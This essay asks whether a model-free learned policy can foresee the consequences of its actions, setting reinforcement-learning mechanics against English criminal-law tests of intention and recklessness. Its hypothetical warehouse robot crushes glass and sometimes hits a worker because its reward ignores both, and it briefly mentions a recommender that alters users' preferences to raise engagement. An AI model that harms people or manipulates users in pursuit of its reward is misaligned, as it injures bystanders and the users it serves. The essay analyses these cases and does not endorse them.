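# Whether a model-free learned policy can foresee the consequences of its actions

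## How a model-free policy chooses what to do

A model-free policy is a rule for choosing actions that a computer program learns by trial and error. The program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and shifts towards the actions that earned more. Its designers don't build a part to predict how an action will change the surroundings. Engineers use such policies to steer robots and play games, and use closely related methods in training language models.

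Whether a policy of this kind can foresee the consequences of what it does is partly a legal question. Several kinds of criminal fault turn on foresight: a court may have to find that the defendant saw a result as virtually certain, or knew of a risk and took it anyway. Those tests grew up around human defendants, who normally have some picture of what will happen next. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, put the difficulty bluntly. When a model-free agent acts and changes the world, it cannot predict what the change will be, and yet much of the law that might govern its conduct refers to a state of mind. (They go on to argue that such agents can have intentions all the same.)

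A system built without a predictive component may still learn to predict during training, so its design is weak evidence that it predicts nothing. Far-sighted behaviour does not establish foresight either. A simple learner at noughts and crosses will learn to set traps several moves deep for a careless opponent, with no model of that opponent and no search through possible continuations.

### States, rewards and values

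Reinforcement learning is the study of learning from reward, and researchers describe almost every task in the same few terms. The agent is whatever learns and decides, and the environment is everything else. At each step, the agent receives a state, which describes the current situation, and picks an action. The environment then returns a reward, which is a single number, and a new state. The transition function, written P(s′ | s, a), gives the probability of each next state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. The standard theory assumes that the state contains everything about the past that is relevant to the future, so the formula doesn't need to include earlier states or actions.

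A policy maps states to actions, or to probabilities over actions. A value function estimates the total reward the agent will collect from a given state onwards. A Q-value is the same estimate for taking a particular action in a particular state. An action that brings no immediate reward may still have a high value because it leads to reward later.

For foresight, the important difference is between the transition function and the value function. Given a state and an action, the transition function returns the possible next states and their probabilities, whereas the value function returns a single number.

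### The warehouse robot

A warehouse robot, the example used from here on, stands at a junction with a parcel to deliver. It can take a short aisle in 20 seconds or a long one in 50. Its designers set the reward at 10 for a delivery, minus 0.1 for each second. The short aisle is therefore worth 10 − 2 = 8 and the long aisle 10 − 5 = 5.

The short aisle has two hazards that the long one lacks. A crate of glass juts into the aisle, and the robot crushes it on 99% of trips. Staff replace the crate as needed. On 0.1% of trips, a worker steps out of a side door and the robot hits them. Neither event slows the robot down and the reward has no term for either, so a trip that breaks the glass or injures a worker still scores 8. The robot's camera captures the crate, whole or crushed, so the glass is at least part of the state the policy receives.

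Both events are side effects, meaning results that are neither the robot's goal nor a means to it. The robot would arrive just as quickly if the crate weren't there. By contrast, Ashton and Franklin describe a recommender system that maximises the time users spend with it. If it has to alter users' preferences to achieve that engagement, the alteration is a means, and on their view the system might intend it. The robot's two side effects differ in probability and call for different legal tests. Anyone who drove down that aisle every day would consider the crushed glass nearly certain and the danger to the worker remote.

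### How the numbers get there

Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, is among the simplest ways to learn Q-values without a model. In its basic form the program keeps a table with one entry for each pair of state and action, and after every step it corrects one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × ( r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) )

Here s is the state the agent was in, a the action it took, r the reward it received and s′ the state it arrived in. The term max Q(s′, a′) is the highest current estimate among the actions available in s′. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards, and the step size α sets how far the table entry moves. The expression in brackets is the error, which is the new estimate of the action's value, r + γ max Q(s′, a′), minus the old estimate, Q(s, a).

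Suppose the short aisle has two legs of 10 seconds each, with the crate in the first, and that γ is 1 and α is 0.1. The table's current entry for taking the short aisle from the junction is 6. Its entry for carrying on from the midpoint is 9, which is correct (10 for the delivery, less 1 for the remaining 10 seconds). The robot turns into the short aisle, crushes the crate, and reaches the midpoint with a reward of −1. The step was worth −1 + 9 = 8, so the error is 8 − 6 = 2. A tenth of that is 0.2, so the entry for the short aisle rises from 6 to 6.2. After 22 such steps it is about 7.8, and with more practice it approaches 8. Watkins and Peter Dayan proved that, in general, the estimates converge on the correct values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the step size shrinks at a suitable rate. To meet the first condition, the agent occasionally picks an action at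 random.

The broken glass doesn't affect this arithmetic. The robot's new state includes the sight of the crushed crate, but the update uses that state only to look up the number 9, which is the same whether the crate is whole or crushed. A robot trained in a warehouse with no crate would finish with the same two entries at the junction, 8 and 5. The entry of 8 accurately forecasts reward, but nobody could tell from it that glass would break.

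Over 1,000 training trips down the short aisle, the robot will crush about 990 crates, but there is about a 37% chance that it never hits a worker. The policy could then go into service without any injuries in its training experience.

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. The policy is usually a neural network, a large formula whose adjustable weights determine the probability of each action. The agent acts for a while and adds up its reward. The algorithm then changes the weights slightly so that actions followed by a better total than usual become more probable, and actions followed by a worse one become less probable. If the robot starts out choosing each aisle half the time, its average score is 6.5. A short trip scores 1.5 above that and a long trip 1.5 below, so both kinds of trip make the robot more likely to choose the short aisle. Many versions also train a value function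 to estimate the usual total. Engineers can discard it when training ends, which leaves the robot with action probabilities but no explicit forecast of anything, including reward.

### Searching and evaluating

An agent with an explicit world model makes the same choice using a component that approximates the transition function. Its designers either program the rules in or train a separate module. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) notes that such a model is not mysterious, because its designers determined where it sits and how it learned. At the junction, the agent can query the model about each aisle, get back the situations likely to follow, query it again about those, and compare the totals. If the model tracks the crate, then before the robot moves, it computes something equivalent to "crate crushed, probability 0.99",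 which an investigator could print out.

An explicit model makes it easy to check whether an agent foresees a particular result, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent does. A model that predicted only position and elapsed time would work well for choosing between aisles, but it would predict nothing about the glass.

The model-free agent with a finished table only compares 8 with 5. Its Q-values already contain the result a search would have produced, so it can pick the better action without running a search or having any information about the state that will follow. Many systems combine the two approaches. TD-Gammon, Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program of the 1990s, learned to evaluate positions by playing against itself, then used those evaluations in a short search that relied on the known odds of the dice. Tesauro found that searching deeper produced better moves but took longer.

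### Training time and acting time

"Model-free" describes how a policy was learned, so the term can mislead readers about how the robot chooses at the junction. Richard Sutton's Dyna-Q, a learning program from 1990, records what followed each action and, between real steps, practises on simulated steps drawn from that record. In a maze of 47 positions, agents that practised 50 simulated steps for every real one found a near-optimal route in about three attempts, while agents that did no such practice needed about 25. The practising agents count as model-based because only they had a model. Once learning stops, though, both kinds of agent choose in the same way, by picking the action with the highest number in a table.

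Engineers commonly freeze a policy before they deploy it, so the function no longer changes. Ashton and Franklin describe the agent as then looking up its actions, because it takes whatever action the function returns for the current state and does not reflect. A frozen robot can crush a thousand crates and treat the next one just as it treated the first, because the corrections it learned from, made by comparing forecasts with outcomes, ended when it was frozen. This matters legally because the foresight has to exist when the defendant acts. Training logs that record many glass breakages are good evidence of what the developers could have known, but they do not establish that anything inside the robot represents the glass as it turns into the aisle.

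Looking up is a fair description of how a table gives an answer, but less obviously of how a neural network does. Backgammon has around 10²⁰ positions, far too many for a table, and any player will meet only a small fraction of them. The network has to calculate answers for positions that never came up in training, using whatever they share with positions that did. In a robot's network, many layers of calculation may lie between the camera image and the choice of aisle. Ashton and Franklin's phrase leaves out what those layers do, which could include working out, in some form, what is about to happen.

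### Brooks's claim and the opposing hypothesis

Researchers have long disagreed about whether intelligent behaviour requires an internal model of the world. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in "Intelligence without representation" (1991) that it does not. Robots at the time were usually designed to build a detailed internal description of their surroundings, plan with it, and only then move. Brooks gave his robots layers of simple behaviours, each connecting sensors to motors more or less directly. He considered the world a better model than any internal description, so his robots sensed their surroundings again whenever they needed information about them.

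Brooks's claim is narrower than his paper's title suggests. A later retrospective, *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective*, quotes him arguing against the assumption that an agent needs "an objective model of the world with individuated entities", which it identifies and tracks over time. It also quotes his remark that critics often attacked the paper for advocating "absolutely no representation". Brooks designed his robots' behaviours by hand, so their success is only indirect evidence about learned policies. Ashton and Franklin liken a policy function to Brooks's architecture, since in both cases behaviour is a direct function of the surroundings. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, take him to hold that all intelligent behaviour can emerge in model-free agents, and they think the recent success of such agents across a wide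 range of tasks has largely confirmed this view.

An early reply, David Kirsh's *Today the earwig, tomorrow man* (1991), appeared in the same volume of the same journal. Kirsh granted that a startling amount of intelligent activity needs no reasoning or thought, but he questioned how far the approach could extend. He argued that an account of perception, learning or control would still need concepts and representations. The choice between two aisles falls within what he conceded, since a robot can make it well, as measured by its reward, with two stored numbers.

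Today's hypothesis against Brooks, unlike Kirsh's, holds that training can produce a world model that the designers didn't build in. Such a model is implicit, meaning that it exists only as information in the policy, in its values or in the network's internal activations. Richens and colleagues see mounting evidence for implicit models in model-free agents, and they prove that one can recover an approximate transition function from the policy of any agent competent at a wide enough range of multi-step goals. Li and colleagues cite earlier reports of map-like representations inside agents that had learned to navigate without a model.

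Li and colleagues count a representation of the current state of the world as a "world model", and they leave the effects of actions to future work. Richens and colleagues require a world model to predict the next state from the current state and the action. Only the second kind of model could amount to foresight. A network that detects a crate ahead represents the current state, but to foresee the damage it would also have to represent that driving on will crush the crate.

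Even an implicit model in this stronger sense might not extend to the glass. Training favours whatever helps a network earn reward, and in this warehouse what happens to the crate doesn't affect the reward. If the robot's network does represent the coming damage, that will be because the information was useful for something else, or because the network learned it as part of a more general model of what happens when a heavy machine drives into things.

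## What a court must find that a defendant foresaw

Even if the robot's network did represent the coming damage, a criminal lawyer would ask what damage it represented, how likely that damage appeared, and whether the representation was there before the robot turned into the aisle. English judges worked out why these details matter over about fifty years of appeals, mostly by people who had done something violent or foolish and denied foreseeing the result.

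The Law Commission, the official law-reform body for England and Wales, ranks the main kinds of fault in its *Homicide Offences Summary of the Consultation Paper* (2026). From most to least blameworthy, they are intention, recklessness and negligence. People can be negligent without foreseeing anything, because a court measures their conduct against that of a reasonable person. Recklessness requires foresight of a risk. Foresight can also lead a jury to find intention, even if the defendant was aiming at something else.

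The line between intention and recklessness matters most in homicide. Murder requires an intention to kill or to cause grievous bodily harm (really serious injury), and it carries a mandatory life sentence. Someone who kills by knowingly running a risk may be guilty of manslaughter, for which a life sentence is optional.

### Foresight of a virtual certainty

In most murder trials, the jury only has to decide whether the defendant aimed to kill or seriously injure someone, and it needs no special instruction about foresight. Oblique intent concerns the rarer cases in which the defendant had some other purpose. According to a summary by the LCCSA, an association of London criminal solicitors, the Court of Appeal said in a 2004 decision that the instruction on virtual certainty helps the prosecution by filling a gap in those rare cases.

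The leading authority is the House of Lords' decision in *R v Woollin* (1998). Woollin lost his temper and threw his three-month-old son onto a hard surface, fracturing the baby's skull and killing him. The prosecution accepted that he had not wanted to kill or seriously injure the child, so he could be guilty of murder only if he had intended serious injury without wanting it.

The trial judge first gave the jury the test of virtual certainty, but after an overnight adjournment he told them they could find intention if Woollin must have realised that there was a "substantial risk" of serious injury. The jury convicted Woollin of murder, and the Court of Appeal upheld the verdict. The House of Lords, then the country's highest court, substituted manslaughter. Lord Steyn, who gave the main speech, said that the phrase "substantial risk" had blurred the line between intention and recklessness.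 He also could not assume that the jury would have reached the same verdict on the right test, since nobody had suggested that Woollin otherwise ill-treated his son and the case for murder was not clear-cut.

The right test came from *R v Nedrick* (1986), in which a man poured paraffin through the front door of a house and set it alight, killing a child. Lord Lane, the Lord Chief Justice, drafted a model direction telling juries not to infer intention unless they are sure that death or serious injury was virtually certain to result from the defendant's actions, barring some unforeseen intervention, and that the defendant appreciated this. The direction therefore has one part about the world and another about the defendant's mind. Someone who wrongly thinks a remote danger is a certainty satisfies only the part about the mind. Lord Steyn endorsed the direction but replaced "infer" with "find".

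Judges had earlier set lower thresholds. In *DPP v Smith* (1961), about a driver who killed a policeman clinging to his car, the House of Lords accepted foresight of death or serious injury as "likely". In *R v Hyam* (1975), a woman had burned down her rival's house and killed the rival's children. The trial judge told the jury it was enough that she knew death or serious injury was highly probable. The Lords upheld the conviction by three to two, but each judge in the majority stated a different threshold. *R v Moloney* (1985) raised the threshold to a probability little short of overwhelming, and *Nedrick* raised it to virtual certainty a year later.

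Lord Steyn acknowledged that under this standard, a terrorist whose bomb kills a member of the disposal team may escape a murder conviction, because he may not have foreseen that death as virtually certain. Lord Steyn thought manslaughter, which can carry a life sentence, was an adequate answer. None of these judges expressed virtual certainty as a percentage.

### Intention itself, or evidence of it

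Lawyers still disagree about whether a jury must find intention once it is sure that the defendant foresaw the result as virtually certain. Lord Steyn wrote that the effect of the direction he approved is that "a result foreseen as virtually certain is an intended result", which would require the jury to find intention. But the direction only sets out when jurors may *not* find intention, so they could be sure of the foresight and still decline to find it.

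The Court of Appeal preferred this looser reading in *R v Matthews and Alleyne* (2003). The defendants had thrown a youth from a bridge into a river, where he drowned, and the trial judge had in effect treated foresight of virtual certainty as intention. The appeal judges said he had turned a rule of evidence into a rule of law, but they upheld the convictions because the mistake had caused no injustice.

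There is a good argument for Lord Steyn's statement as it stands. By this point the jury has accepted that the defendant may not have wanted the result, and it is hard to say what further fact about his mind they should look for. Under the looser reading, two juries might also reach opposite verdicts on identical findings. But that reading lets jurors acquit people whose foresight seems innocent. The usual example is a doctor who gives a dying patient painkillers knowing they will shorten the patient's life. In 1957 Mr Justice Devlin told the jury trying Dr John Bodkin Adams that a doctor may do what is necessary to relieve pain even if it incidentally shortens life.

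When the Law Commission proposed a statutory definition in 2006, it kept the permissive wording, under which a jury *may* find intention if the defendant thought the result virtually certain. The government did not implement the Commission's proposals on homicide offences. In June 2026 the Commission opened a new consultation, which provisionally proposes to split murder into a first degree, for those who intended to kill, and a second degree, for those who intended serious injury. A jury applying the virtual-certainty test under that scheme would have to decide whether the defendant foresaw death or serious injury, whereas at present either is enough. Responses are due by 30 September 2026, and the final report is expected in 2028 (Law Commission, *Law of homicide*, 2026).

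On both readings, the prosecution has to prove the foresight. The dispute is only about how much it establishes.

### Awareness of a risk

The modern test for recklessness comes from *R v Cunningham* (1957), which the House of Lords reviewed in *R v Savage* (1991). Cunningham stole a gas meter from a cellar and fractured the pipe. Gas seeped into the house next door and endangered the life of Mrs Wade, who was asleep there. The prosecution had to show that Cunningham had acted "maliciously", and the appeal court quashed his conviction because the trial judge had explained that word wrongly. The court adopted the legal scholar C. S. Kenny's 1902 definition, under which a person acts maliciously if they intend the particular kind of harm that occurred, or foresee that it might occur and take the risk anyway. The jury should have decided whether Cunningham foresaw that removing the meter might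 injure someone.

In *R v Caldwell* (1981) the House of Lords widened recklessness to include people who had not foreseen any risk. Caldwell had been drunk when he set fire to a hotel with guests inside, and said it had not occurred to him that anyone might be in danger. The Criminal Damage Act 1971 uses the word "reckless" where an older statute had "maliciously". Lord Diplock, for a three-to-two majority, held that a person is reckless under the Act if he creates an obvious risk of damage and either recognises the risk and carries on, or gives no thought to whether there is one.

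Lord Diplock's reasons were practical. Only the accused knows what went through his mind, and he may not remember it accurately once he has calmed down or sobered up. Lord Diplock doubted that jurors could reliably distinguish a man who noticed a risk and hoped it would not happen from one who never considered it, and he thought the two equally blameworthy. Lord Edmund-Davies dissented, arguing that if a defendant says of a risk that "it never crossed my mind", a jury cannot convict him of recklessness on those words alone merely because the risk should have crossed his mind.

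His view prevailed 22 years later in *R v G* (2003). Two boys, aged 11 and 12, went into the yard behind a shop at night, set fire to newspapers and threw them under a plastic bin. They left the fire burning, and it spread to the shop and adjoining buildings, causing about £1 million of damage. They had expected the papers to burn themselves out on the concrete floor, according to *Chapter 13 Interactive key cases*, a set of summaries for law students from Oxford University Press. Everyone at the trial accepted that neither boy had seen any risk that the fire would spread. The trial judge, bound by *Caldwell*, told the jury to consider what would have been obvious to a reasonable man and to make no allowance for the boys' age. The jury convicted them.

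The House of Lords allowed the boys' appeals and overruled *Caldwell*. The Law Gazette's *Disclosure of information by prosecution* summarises Lord Bingham's reasons among its case reports. His first reason was that conviction for a serious crime should require a culpable state of mind, not just proof that the defendant caused harm. He thought taking an obvious and significant risk was clearly blameworthy, but doing something risky without perceiving the danger was not. Someone who failed to perceive it might be stupid or unimaginative, but he did not think either failing deserved punishment. He considered it neither moral nor just to convict anyone, least of all a child, because of what somebody else would have realised. He also thought Lord Diplock had misread the statute, since Parliament had modernised the word "maliciously" without meaning to change the fault it described.

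Since then, a person has been reckless about a result under the 1971 Act if he was aware of a risk that it would occur and it was unreasonable, in the circumstances known to him, to take that risk. A court judges reasonableness by an objective standard, but applies it to the facts as the defendant knew them. Lord Bingham made an exception for people who fail to see a risk because they chose to get drunk, so Caldwell's excuse that he was drunk would still have failed.

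### American and German alternatives

Under section 2.02 of the American Law Institute's Model Penal Code of 1962, on which many US states have drawn, a person causes a result *knowingly* if he is aware that his conduct is practically certain to cause it. This is close to Nedrick's test, but the drafters made knowledge a separate category from purpose and defined murder to include killing in either state of mind. They therefore did not need to decide whether foresight of a certainty is a form of intention.

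The Code defines recklessness more narrowly than Lord Bingham does. The defendant must consciously disregard a risk that is both "substantial and unjustifiable", and doing so must be a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would behave. A person who should have been aware of such a risk but wasn't is negligent, so the boys in *R v G* could not have been reckless under the Code either.

Some civil-law courts, including Germany's, recognise a form of intention called *dolus eventualis*. It covers a person who sees that a result is possible and accepts it, or at least reconciles himself to it. Someone who sees the same possibility but seriously trusts that it will not happen is only negligent. A prosecutor can therefore prove intention without showing that the defendant thought the result virtually certain, but must prove his attitude towards the result as well as his foresight of it.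 In English law that attitude makes no difference to recklessness. Lord Diplock noted in *Caldwell* that even under the *Cunningham* test, a man who saw the risk and trusted to luck was at fault.

### Proof from conduct and circumstances

In *Smith*, the case of the policeman on the car, the House of Lords set a low threshold. It also treated Smith as having foreseen whatever a reasonable person in his position would have foreseen. Parliament reversed this second rule in section 8 of the Criminal Justice Act 1967. Under that section, a jury need not conclude that a defendant foresaw a result merely because it was a natural and probable consequence of his actions. The jury must decide from all the evidence whether he actually foresaw it, drawing whatever inferences seem proper.

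Under a subjective test, a jury can find that a defendant foresaw a risk even if he denies having thought of it. Lord Bingham made this point in *R v G*, in reply to critics who worry about such denials, and the High Court of Australia quoted him in *Banditt v The Queen* (2005). He observed that defendants rarely admit to intending harm, yet juries readily infer intention from the circumstances, the probabilities and what the person did and said at the time. They can infer recklessness in the same way when the evidence shows that the defendant must have thought of the risk. The Australian court also quoted a remark from Lord Edmund-Davies's dissent that a defendant who says he "closed his mind" to a risk must first have realised that it was there.

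This reasoning differs from the reasonable-person test. Jurors are bound to consider what most people would have noticed, but they use it as evidence of what the defendant noticed, and other evidence can outweigh it. "Anyone would have seen that the fire might spread" is a good reason to think that an adult arsonist saw it, but a much weaker one when the defendant is 11. Under *Caldwell*, by contrast, the boys' age and actual beliefs could not help them. Jurors can draw such inferences about people because they know a good deal about how people perceive things and learn from experience, but they have no comparable knowledge of learned policies.

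The case of Philip Parmenter, which the House of Lords decided together with Savage's, shows how easily what a defendant foresaw can be confused with what he ought to have foreseen. Parmenter had injured the bones of his baby son's legs and right forearm during the child's first three months, and said he had not realised that his way of handling the boy would hurt him. The judge told the jury it was enough that he "should have foreseen" some harm. The judge had taken the phrase from an earlier judgment, where it meant "did foresee", but jurors would naturally hear it as "ought to have foreseen". The Court of Appeal had little doubt that Parmenter ought to have realised he would cause injury, but it quashed the convictions because the jury might never have considered what he had in fact foreseen.

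### Content, degree and timing

Susan Savage's appeal concerned how closely the harm a defendant foresaw must match the harm done. In a pub, she threw a pint of beer over a former girlfriend of her husband's. The glass left her hand and broke, and a piece cut the woman's wrist. To convict Savage of unlawful wounding under section 20 of the Offences Against the Person Act 1861, the jury had to find that she foresaw some physical harm to some person. That harm could be minor and didn't have to be a wound, but foreseeing that the woman would get wet was not enough.

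The legal scholars Glanville Williams and J. C. Smith had argued that the defendant must foresee harm of the same legal category as the offence. Lord Ackner replied that English law had no such general principle, because even a murderer need only intend serious injury. But he accepted a limit on the *kind* of harm, explaining that Kenny's "particular kind of harm" meant harm to people as opposed to property. For the lesser offence of assault causing actual bodily harm, the prosecution need not prove that the defendant foresaw any injury, and both Savage and Parmenter were eventually convicted of that offence.

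A claim of foresight must specify its *content*, which is the result the defendant foresaw, and its *degree*, which is how likely the defendant thought that result was. How precise the content must be depends on the offence. Woollin's murder conviction was overturned because the judge had told the jury that foresight of a substantial risk was enough, when the law required foresight of a virtual certainty.

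The last requirement is *timing*. Even in *Caldwell*, Lord Diplock said that the guilty state of mind must be the defendant's own and must exist when he does the act. In a German case, two men racing through central Berlin in 2016 ran a red light and killed another driver. A Berlin court convicted both of murder by *dolus eventualis*, finding that they had accepted the risk of a death no later than when they entered the junction. The Federal Court of Justice overturned the verdicts in 2018 because, on the trial court's own findings, the men could no longer have avoided the crash by then. The judges at a retrial found that the men had accepted the risk earlier, and in 2020 the Federal Court upheld the murder conviction of the man whose car struck the victim.

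### A human driver in the short aisle

Suppose a forklift driver takes over the robot's deliveries. She has worked in the warehouse for a year and knows the short aisle well. The crate of glass belongs to a customer who hasn't consented to its loss.

The driver can see the crate of glass and knows that her truck will almost certainly crush it. She wants to save 30 seconds, and she neither wants to break the glass nor gains anything from breaking it, so her case fits the pattern of oblique intent. She foresees damage to someone else's property, and she foresees it at the right time if she has it in mind as she turns in. The damage can still be a virtual certainty even though the crate survives on 1% of trips. If it survives only when something unusual happens, such as a colleague having pushed it back against the wall, those trips fall within Nedrick's exception for an unforeseen intervention.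 However, Lord Steyn was defining intention for murder, and said that the word need not mean the same throughout the criminal law. A prosecutor could avoid this issue, because recklessness is enough for criminal damage.

The worker behind the side door is injured on one trip in a thousand. That is too rare to be virtually certain, so the question is whether the driver was reckless. Her knowledge that the glass will break doesn't help the prosecution, because a crushed crate is only damage to property. The court must find that she was aware someone might step out and get hurt.

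If she was aware of the risk, the court has to decide whether it was unreasonable to take it. Lord Bingham set no minimum probability. Saving half a minute does not justify a one-in-a-thousand chance of running somebody over, and the overall chance of hitting someone grows with every trip she makes. Under the Model Penal Code, her lawyer could argue that the risk on any single trip was not "substantial". In Germany, whether she acted intentionally would depend partly on whether she had accepted that a worker might be hurt or seriously trusted herself to brake in time.

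What she must have foreseen also depends on the charge. If the truck breaks a worker's leg, section 20 requires only that she foresaw some injury, even one as minor as a bruised shin. If the worker dies, the Law Commission's proposed offence of reckless manslaughter would require that she was aware of a risk of death or serious injury. She might still be guilty of gross negligence manslaughter without having foreseen anything, provided there was a serious and obvious risk of death that was reasonably foreseeable and her conduct was exceptionally bad.

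A driver on her first day might intend the damage to the crate without being reckless about the worker, if nobody has told her about the side door. Learning about the door after the accident would not change that. The experienced driver is harder to judge if she has passed the door so often that she no longer thinks about it, but could describe the danger at once if asked.

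## Whether awareness requires conscious attention in criminal law

The experienced forklift driver is the closest human comparison to a trained policy. She drives past the side door out of habit, without thinking about a danger she could describe if asked. Judges and legal philosophers have argued for decades about whether such knowledge counts as awareness of a risk.

### A telephone and a haystack

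One night in January 1975, Daryl Parker fell asleep on the last train home, missed his stop and woke up at Baldock in Hertfordshire. According to the Court of Appeal transcript of *R v Parker (Daryl)* (1976), he apparently had to pay the excess fare, the station staff would not let him use their telephone, and he could not reach a taxi firm from the kiosk outside. Two police officers saw him bring the handset down hard on the telephone twice, and found part of the rest broken. Parker said that he was simply reacting to his frustration and that it had not occurred to him that he might damage the telephone. The jury convicted him of criminal damage.

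The appeal judges upheld Parker's conviction. According to the case digest *Regina v Parker (Daryl)*, they held that he was fully aware of the circumstances, and that if he did not know of any risk, he was "deliberately closing his mind to the obvious". They reworded the definition of recklessness to cover people who close their minds in this way. Lord Justice Geoffrey Lane added, in a passage quoted in LawTeacher's *R v Parker*, that a man cannot escape liability by saying he never considered the obvious consequences because he was in a "self-induced state of temper".

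Lane returned to the problem in *R v Stephenson* (1979). Stephenson, a homeless man with schizophrenia, crept into a hollow in a haystack to sleep, felt cold and lit a fire, which destroyed the stack. A psychiatrist testified that his illness might have prevented him from seeing the danger as other people would. The trial judge told the jury that people close their minds to the obvious for all kinds of reasons, and that schizophrenia might be one of them. The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction because the idea of danger might never have entered Stephenson's mind. It held that a defendant is reckless only if knowledge of the risk entered his mind, even if he then suppressed it or drove it out. An angry man who pushes the risk to the back of his mind is still reckless, because bad temper does not normally stop people from knowing that things break.

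This rule is clearer than Parker's, but it doesn't fit Parker's own case well. Crosby (2008), in *Recklessness*, thinks Parker quite possibly didn't have even a fleeting thought of damaging the telephone, which would leave him with nothing to suppress. She also reports the legal scholar Diane Birch's argument that when someone acts on the spur of the moment, a flash of awareness may come too late for them to stop. If so, it is hard to see why the flash should matter morally.

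The conviction is easier to defend if Parker was aware of the risk without thinking about it. He knew what he was holding and how hard he was swinging it, and most adults who know those things also know, without a separate thought, that plastic breaks. *R v G* did not settle whether a person can be aware of a risk in this way.

### Wilful blindness

Closing one's mind to a risk resembles wilful blindness, a doctrine under which courts treat people as knowing a fact if they suspected it and deliberately avoided finding out. The standard example is a courier who suspects that a suitcase contains drugs and therefore leaves it shut. In *Westminster City Council v Croyalgrange* (1986), about an unlicensed sex shop, Lord Bridge said that a court may find knowledge where a defendant did not ask because he suspected the truth and did not want it confirmed. In *Global-Tech v SEB* (2011), the US Supreme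 Court required that the defendant believe the fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it.

Without the suspicion, the courier has no reason to avoid looking and is merely incurious, or at worst careless. The High Court reasoned similarly in *Booth v Crown Prosecution Service* (2006), where a pedestrian who had taken alcohol and cannabis ran into the road and damaged a car. The magistrates found that he knew the risks of crossing without looking but had closed his mind to them. The judges upheld his conviction for criminal damage, treating his closed mind as a sign that he was aware of the risks, much as Lord Edmund-Davies had in *Caldwell*. They also accepted that the risk of a collision included the risk of damaging the car.

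Wilful blindness therefore can't give a policy awareness it lacks. If nothing in the warehouse robot registers that a worker might be behind the door, the robot has no suspicion to avoid confirming. An engineer who suspects that the robot is hitting people and switches off its incident log may well be wilfully blind, but that doesn't make the robot aware of the risk.

### Awareness as a conscious thought

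The most demanding account treats awareness as an occurrent thought, one that is going through the person's mind at the time. Larry Alexander and Kimberly Ferzan take a position of this kind in *Crime and Culpability* (2009). They would require conscious awareness of risk for every crime, as Simons reports in *Retributivism Refined*. The main argument for their position is that awareness gives a person control, because someone who has the danger in mind can decide at that moment whether to go on. A review in the online law journal Jotwell argues that someone whose attention is elsewhere can control the failure only indirectly, for instance by doing something beforehand to make sure she remembers.

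Antony Duff (1990), in *Intention, Agency and Criminal Liability*, objects that requiring conscious attention misdescribes ordinary awareness. A motorist's knowledge of her car, the road and the conditions guides her driving without her consciously thinking about it. A conscious thought isn't enough for awareness either, because she could idly think "this might kill someone" without believing it. Duff holds that a person's awareness shows in what she does, in what she could say without pausing to work it out, and in whether the result surprises her.

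Ferzan had already relaxed the requirement of conscious attention in *Opaque Recklessness* (2001), which concerns people who knowingly do something risky without thinking about why it is risky. She still requires a conscious choice to take a risk, but the person need not have its full extent in mind. A motorist who thinks "this is dangerous" would be reckless even without picturing the injuries.

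Ferzan's concession removes the requirement of a silent commentary, but the forklift driver has no thought of danger at all as she passes the side door. On the occurrent view, she is at most negligent. A driver in her first week, who has been told about the door and thinks nervously about it each time she passes, would be reckless for driving the same way. Repeating a risk until it became routine would thus reduce a person's fault, which is hard to accept.

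### Awareness as latent belief

Even lawyers who require actual foresight have often accepted less than conscious thought. Crosby quotes a 1978 textbook by Glanville Williams, a leading defender of the subjective test, in which knowledge includes "information that may be summoned to the mind at will". In *R v Murphy* (1980), a case about reckless driving, the Court of Appeal accepted knowledge stored in the brain and available if called on.

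According to Sarch's *Review of Findlay Stark, Culpable Carelessness* (2017), Stark argues in *Culpable Carelessness* (2016) that to be aware of a risk is to believe that it exists. On this account, believing something means having enough of the relevant dispositions, such as agreeing when asked and behaving as if it were true. People keep many of these dispositions while thinking about something else.

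This need not make almost everyone reckless, because Stark requires a belief in a specific risk attached to what the person is doing. Duff notes that even a negligent motorist normally knows that driving fast into a sharp bend is dangerous, and would see the danger if she applied that knowledge to her own speed. If she sees the bend but doesn't connect it with what she knows about bends in general, she lacks the belief Stark requires. Stark classes her as negligent, and blames her if her failure to make the connection shows insufficient concern for others.

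Stark's distinction is sound but can be difficult to apply. If an investigator asks the forklift driver whether somebody might step out of the side door, she may say yes because she already believed it or because the question made her work it out. Her driving is better evidence. If she slows down beside that door without thinking about it, and nowhere else in the aisle, she is acting on something she knows.

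Alexander Greenberg (2023), in *Awareness and the Recklessness/Negligence Distinction*, treats awareness as a standing state that can affect behaviour without appearing in consciousness, as when a motorist changes down a gear for a roundabout. He argues that people can respond to a reason only if they are aware of the fact that provides it. Someone unaware that he is about to hammer through a wall to his neighbour's side may stop because he is tired, but not because he is about to break through. Because a reckless person is aware of the risk, he has an opportunity to respond to it, which a negligent person lacks. Greenberg thinks this makes the reckless person more blameworthy, other things being equal.

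Sarch also objects to Stark's account because beliefs can be false, and it sounds wrong to say that someone is aware of a danger that doesn't exist. He imagines Falecia, who phones a film studio with a threat that she believes may terrify people, although her voice is too cartoonish for anyone to take the threat seriously. Stark would leave whether the risk was real to the act element of the offence, but Sarch replies that some statutes are too loosely drafted for that to work. However, he accepts that Falecia is very likely as blameworthy as a caller whose belief is true, so a false prediction can still be evidence of a guilty mind.

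### Forgetting a danger

Douglas Husak takes awareness to be a kind of knowledge. In a 2011 article, he argued that many people whom lawyers call negligent for forgetting a danger they had created may instead be reckless, because a person can forget to think of something and still know it.

A parent who drives to work and forgets the baby asleep in the back of the car is a hard case for this view. Breitfeld (2020), in *Hot-Car Deaths and Forgotten-Baby Syndrome*, distinguishes parents who truly forget from those who take a calculated risk. A parent who has truly forgotten might still remember immediately if a colleague asked where the baby was, so on Husak's approach the parent arguably knew all along.

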